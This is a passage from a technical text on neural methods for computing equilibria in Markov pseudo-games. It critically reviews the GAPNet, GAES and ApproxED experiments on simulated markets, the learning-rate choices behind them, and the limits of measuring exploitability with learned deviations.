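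So the part of the theorem about average exploitability still holds, but the part that extends it to every starting distribution does not, and neither does the claim that the algorithm approximately satisfies the necessary conditions for a GMPE. The problem arises because states share parameters, as they must in a neural network. If each state had its own parameters and play never moved between states, the gradients for different states could not cancel, and each would be at most $1/\mu(s)$ times the overall gradient. With several players and play that moves between states, even separate parameters may not be enough. The gradient in each state then combines terms from ordinary play and from every player's deviation. These visit the state at different rates, and nothing in the proof prevents the terms from cancelling.

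The step from the average to every state does work for the exploitability itself. It is never negative, so nothing can cancel, and if the average is $\varphi$ then

$$\varphi_s\le\frac{\varphi}{\mu(s)}$$

in any state with positive starting probability. For the two firms, with normal and reduced days equally likely as starts, an average exploitability of 0.01 leaves at most 0.02 in either state. With a continuum of states, at most a tenth of the starting states, weighted by $\mu$, can have an exploitability above ten times the average. A user who wants a GMPE therefore learns more from the measured exploitability of a run, computed with well-trained deviations, than from the size of its gradient.

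## Experiments with neural-network policies and deviations

The convergence theorem for Markov pseudo-games guarantees only a nearly stationary point of exploitability, and it does not cover neural networks with hidden layers. Goktas and colleagues nevertheless trained such networks, one for the policies and one for the deviations, and reported low exploitability in simulated economies.

### Markets as Markov pseudo-games

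Each consumer in these economies starts the day with an endowment $e_i$ of goods. It chooses goods to consume, $x_i$, and a portfolio of assets, $y_i$. An asset pays out goods the next day, in amounts that depend on a random world state, and a consumer can borrow by selling assets it does not own. At goods prices $p$ and asset prices $q$, the consumer's budget is

$$p\cdot x_i+q\cdot y_i\le p\cdot e_i .$$

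One more player, the auctioneer, sets the prices and earns the value of excess demand,

$$p\cdot\sum_i(x_i-e_i)+q\cdot\sum_iy_i ,$$

so it gains by raising the price of anything that consumers want more of than there is. The prices limit what consumers can buy, and the portfolios change the next day's endowments, which makes the economy a Markov pseudo-game. In a market equilibrium, every consumer does as well as its budget allows from every state, and demand exceeds supply for no good or asset.

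Goktas and colleagues state that the market equilibria are exactly the GMPEs of this game, but their printed definition also forbids a consumer from taking more of a good than the others leave, which creates extra equilibria. Suppose two consumers each get utility $\sqrt{gh}$ from amounts $g$ and $h$ of two goods, and own $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$. At equal prices, both would trade to $(0.5,0.5)$ and raise their utility from 0.3 to 0.5. But if both consume what they own, nothing is left for either to buy, and the auctioneer earns zero whatever it charges. No trade is therefore a GMPE at any prices. The proof omits the extra limit. Without it, at least one consumer would want to trade at any prices, so the false equilibrium disappears.

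### The economies, the baseline and the metrics

The main experiments have 10 consumers, 10 goods, 1 asset and 5 world states, so a joint action consists of 121 numbers. Consumers have one of three types of utility. Linear utility is a weighted sum of the amounts of the goods, so one good can replace another. Cobb-Douglas utility is a product of powers of these amounts, so consumers want some of everything. Leontief utility depends only on the good that is scarcest relative to the proportions the consumer needs.

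Goktas and colleagues drew six random economies, one with deterministic transitions and one with random transitions for each of three utility types. In the deterministic economies, the total supply of each good is 1 on the first day, and every consumer receives 0.01 of each good on every later day. In the economies with random transitions, endowments and the world state change at random every day. Each run lasts 30 days.

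They compare their method, which they call a generative adversarial policy network (GAPNet), with the neural projection method, also known as deep equilibrium nets. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that a deep equilibrium net needs no solved examples. Its loss measures how badly its policies violate the equilibrium conditions, and gradient descent reduces that loss without an adversary. Both methods use the same network architecture in this comparison.

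Three metrics assess the results:

- Total first-order violation measures how far the players' actions are from meeting the conditions for a best action.
- Average Bellman error is the gap between a state's estimated value and the value that follows from the current actions.
- Exploitability comes from training the deviation network for 1,000 episodes against the finished policies.

Goktas and colleagues divide each metric by its average over 50 random policy profiles. The baseline minimises the first two metrics. As printed, both formulas sum the errors over all states before squaring, so a positive error in one state can cancel a negative one in another. The Bellman error is also zero for any policy, however bad, if the value estimates are correct.

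### What the runs found

In the deterministic economies, the baseline did well on the metrics it minimises, and GAPNet did well on all three. With random transitions, the baseline did worse, while GAPNet still reached low values on every metric in every economy. Goktas and colleagues report these results as plots and give no final values in the text. Under random transitions, GAPNet estimated its loss from 100 samples and the baseline from only 10, because the baseline needs much more memory. Some of the baseline's worse performance there may therefore be due to sampling noise.

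A larger test had 20 consumers, 20 goods, 5 assets and 10 world states, which raises the joint action to 525 numbers. Training was slightly less stable and more sensitive to the learning rates, which Goktas and colleagues do not list for this test. Exploitability still fell close to zero.

Goktas and colleagues also checked whether the learned behaviour makes economic sense. Consumers with linear utility spent 97–98% of their wealth on current consumption, those with Leontief utility nearly 99%, and those with Cobb-Douglas utility 88–90%. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, more patient consumers invested more. The researchers regard these patterns as classical predictions of consumer theory.

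Those predictions describe one consumer facing fixed prices, not a whole market. In the market, every asset one consumer holds is another's debt, and nobody can store goods. Consumers as a group therefore spend all of their wealth on goods in an exact equilibrium, whatever their utility. If everyone becomes more patient, asset prices should rise until net investment is zero again. Because the consumers' endowments come from the same range, their average spending share should also be close to 100%. With a share of 88–90%, about a tenth of their wealth is either unspent or invested in assets that no one is selling. The Cobb-Douglas policies can therefore have low exploitability relative to random policies and still leave the market clearly out of balance.

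### Two earlier designs

*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* describes GAES, a system that learns to solve a family of games, whereas most methods compute an equilibrium for one game at a time. Its policy network takes a game's parameters as input and outputs an action profile. Its deviation network takes the parameters and the profile and outputs a feasible alternative action for each player. After training, GAES solves a new game with a single pass through the policy network.

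GAES was tested on one-shot economies with 3 buyers and 5 goods. The experiments used 5,000 generated economies for each of six classes of utility function, with 500 held back for validation and 500 for testing. The baselines were exploitability descent and tâtonnement, a rule that raises the price of goods in excess demand. GAES had the lowest average exploitability in five of the six classes. Tâtonnement did better for gross substitutes, where a higher price for one good increases demand for the others and tâtonnement is guaranteed to converge. Even there, GAES reached a normalised exploitability of 0.005, which is 1/200 of the average over all action profiles. Such ratios do not determine percentile ranks, although the GAES developers treat them that way.

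The baselines were at a disadvantage here too, because each used one learning rate for a whole class of economies, whereas tâtonnement's guarantee requires a rate suited to each economy.

In the Scarf economy, a well-known example with three buyers and three goods, tâtonnement failed in a way that a better rate might not fix. When it started from GAES's output plus some noise, its prices spiralled outwards and settled into an orbit, while GAES's prices stayed close to equilibrium.

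GAES also solved a model of the Kyoto Protocol in which two countries choose emissions and can offset them by investing in each other's green projects. Earlier analysis had derived which type of equilibrium to expect at different revenue levels. GAES predicted most of the types correctly and misclassified two as neighbouring types with almost the same actions.

In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm train deviations for one game at a time. Their best-response network has a single hidden layer of 32 units, and the version with several candidate responses keeps ten per player. At first, if one candidate beat all the others everywhere, the rest received no gradient and never improved. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training all ten with weights based on rank, giving the best candidate ten times the weight of the worst.

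Each experiment consisted of 64 trials and compared both versions with about ten gradient methods, including extragradient. The games ranged from the bilinear payoff $xy$ to simplified poker and small GANs. Both versions converged fastest in most of the games. In three-player matching pennies, and in a three-action game by Shapley in which fictitious play cycles, both versions converged while all the other methods diverged. The baselines did not include ADA, the nested method of Goktas and Greenwald, because it takes several ascent steps per update. All methods used the same learning rate of 0.001, so some baselines might have done better with tuning.

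### Learning rates in practice

| Experiment | Policy rate | Deviation rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPNet, deterministic economies | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| GAPNet, random economies | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | same | 1 |
| GAES, linear | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |
| GAES, Cobb-Douglas | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| GAES, Leontief | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| GAES, gross substitutes | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10 |
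| GAES, gross complements | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| GAES, mixed | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| GAES, Scarf economy | 0.0000033 | 0.0000015 | 0.45 |
| GAES, Kyoto model | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| ApproxED, most games | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

These ratios are far from those the theory requires. With the constants set to one as before, the theorem for Markov pseudo-games requires a ratio of 10,000 and about $10^{10}$ steps at $\varepsilon=0.1$. GAPNet used equal rates and 2,000 episodes. A grid search chose its learning rates using first-order violation and Bellman error, not exploitability.

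As a partial substitute for separate learning speeds, GAES trains its deviation network for 10,000 steps on random economies and random actions before the policies start to learn. The learning-rate ratios for GAES are also not directly comparable with those in the theory, because the Adam optimiser rescales every step by the size of recent gradients.

Another reason why equal rates can work is that the deviations are functions of the policies' actions. In the general-sum game with payoffs $-\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and $-\tfrac12y^2+2xy$, deviations that are plain numbers had to learn more than three times as fast as the policies. Let them be $b_x=\sigma y$ and $b_y=\sigma x$ instead, where each player learns its own slope, starting from $\sigma=0$. The best slope is 2 whatever the policies are, so the deviations no longer have a moving target. If both players start at the same point, so that $x=y$,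 small steps with a ratio of $r$ give

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(\sigma-1)(\sigma-3)\,x,\qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dt}=r\,x^2(2-\sigma).$$

The policies move away from the equilibrium while $\sigma$ is below 1 and return once it is above 1, so they converge at every ratio. The ratio determines only how far they move away first. From a start close to the equilibrium, $x$ reaches about 1.27 at equal rates and 0.13 at a ratio of 100.

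Something similar may explain part of the pattern in GAES. The best way for a Cobb-Douglas buyer to divide its budget among the goods does not depend on their prices, and a ratio of 0.1 was enough. For a Leontief buyer, it does depend on prices, and the search selected a ratio of 1,000. But it also depends on prices in the mixed economies, where the search again selected 0.1, so the pattern is not reliable.

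### What a learned deviation can miss

Exploitability is a maximum over all deviations, so a value measured by training one network to deviate is only a lower bound, apart from sampling noise. The baseline's high value in the random economies therefore shows that its policies are exploitable, but GAPNet's low value may mean only that that network failed to find a good deviation.

Experiments with GAES tested how much a weak deviation matters, using two-player games with 300 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The exact best response was replaced with a softmax of the action payoffs, multiplied by 100 or by 10, or with a small trained network. The results hardly changed in some games. They became much worse in Bertrand oligopoly, where the seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and in the traveller's dilemma, where both players receive the lower of the two amounts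 requested. In these games a good deviation has to pick one exact action.

The error can be large. Suppose one action has a payoff 0.1 higher than the other 299, which all have the same payoff, and the current policy never uses it. With a multiplier of 100, the softmax plays the best action 98.7% of the time, so the measured gain is close to the true gain of 0.1. With a multiplier of 10, it plays that action only 0.9% of the time, and the measured gain is about 0.0009.

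Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of measurement in *Approximate Exploitability* by training an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, the best response's gain converged to the true exploitability. In large games, where nobody can compute the true value, it learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, a strong self-play method. GAPNet's deviation network was trained for only 1,000 episodes of gradient ascent, so a stronger search might find deviations that the network missed.

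Leontief utility has a corner exactly at the consumer's best bundle, which violates the theorem's smoothness assumption. GAPNet still reached low exploitability there, and Goktas and colleagues suggest that neural networks act as smooth approximations. But the smaller of two smooth functions still has a corner wherever they cross, so a smooth network does not remove the corner by itself. Averaging over random states can remove it. For example, $|x-c|$ has a corner at $c$, but its average over all $c$ between $-1$ and 1 is $(x^2+1)/2$ for $x$ in that range, which is smooth. Small learning rates also help, because they shrink the oscillation that remains at a corner.
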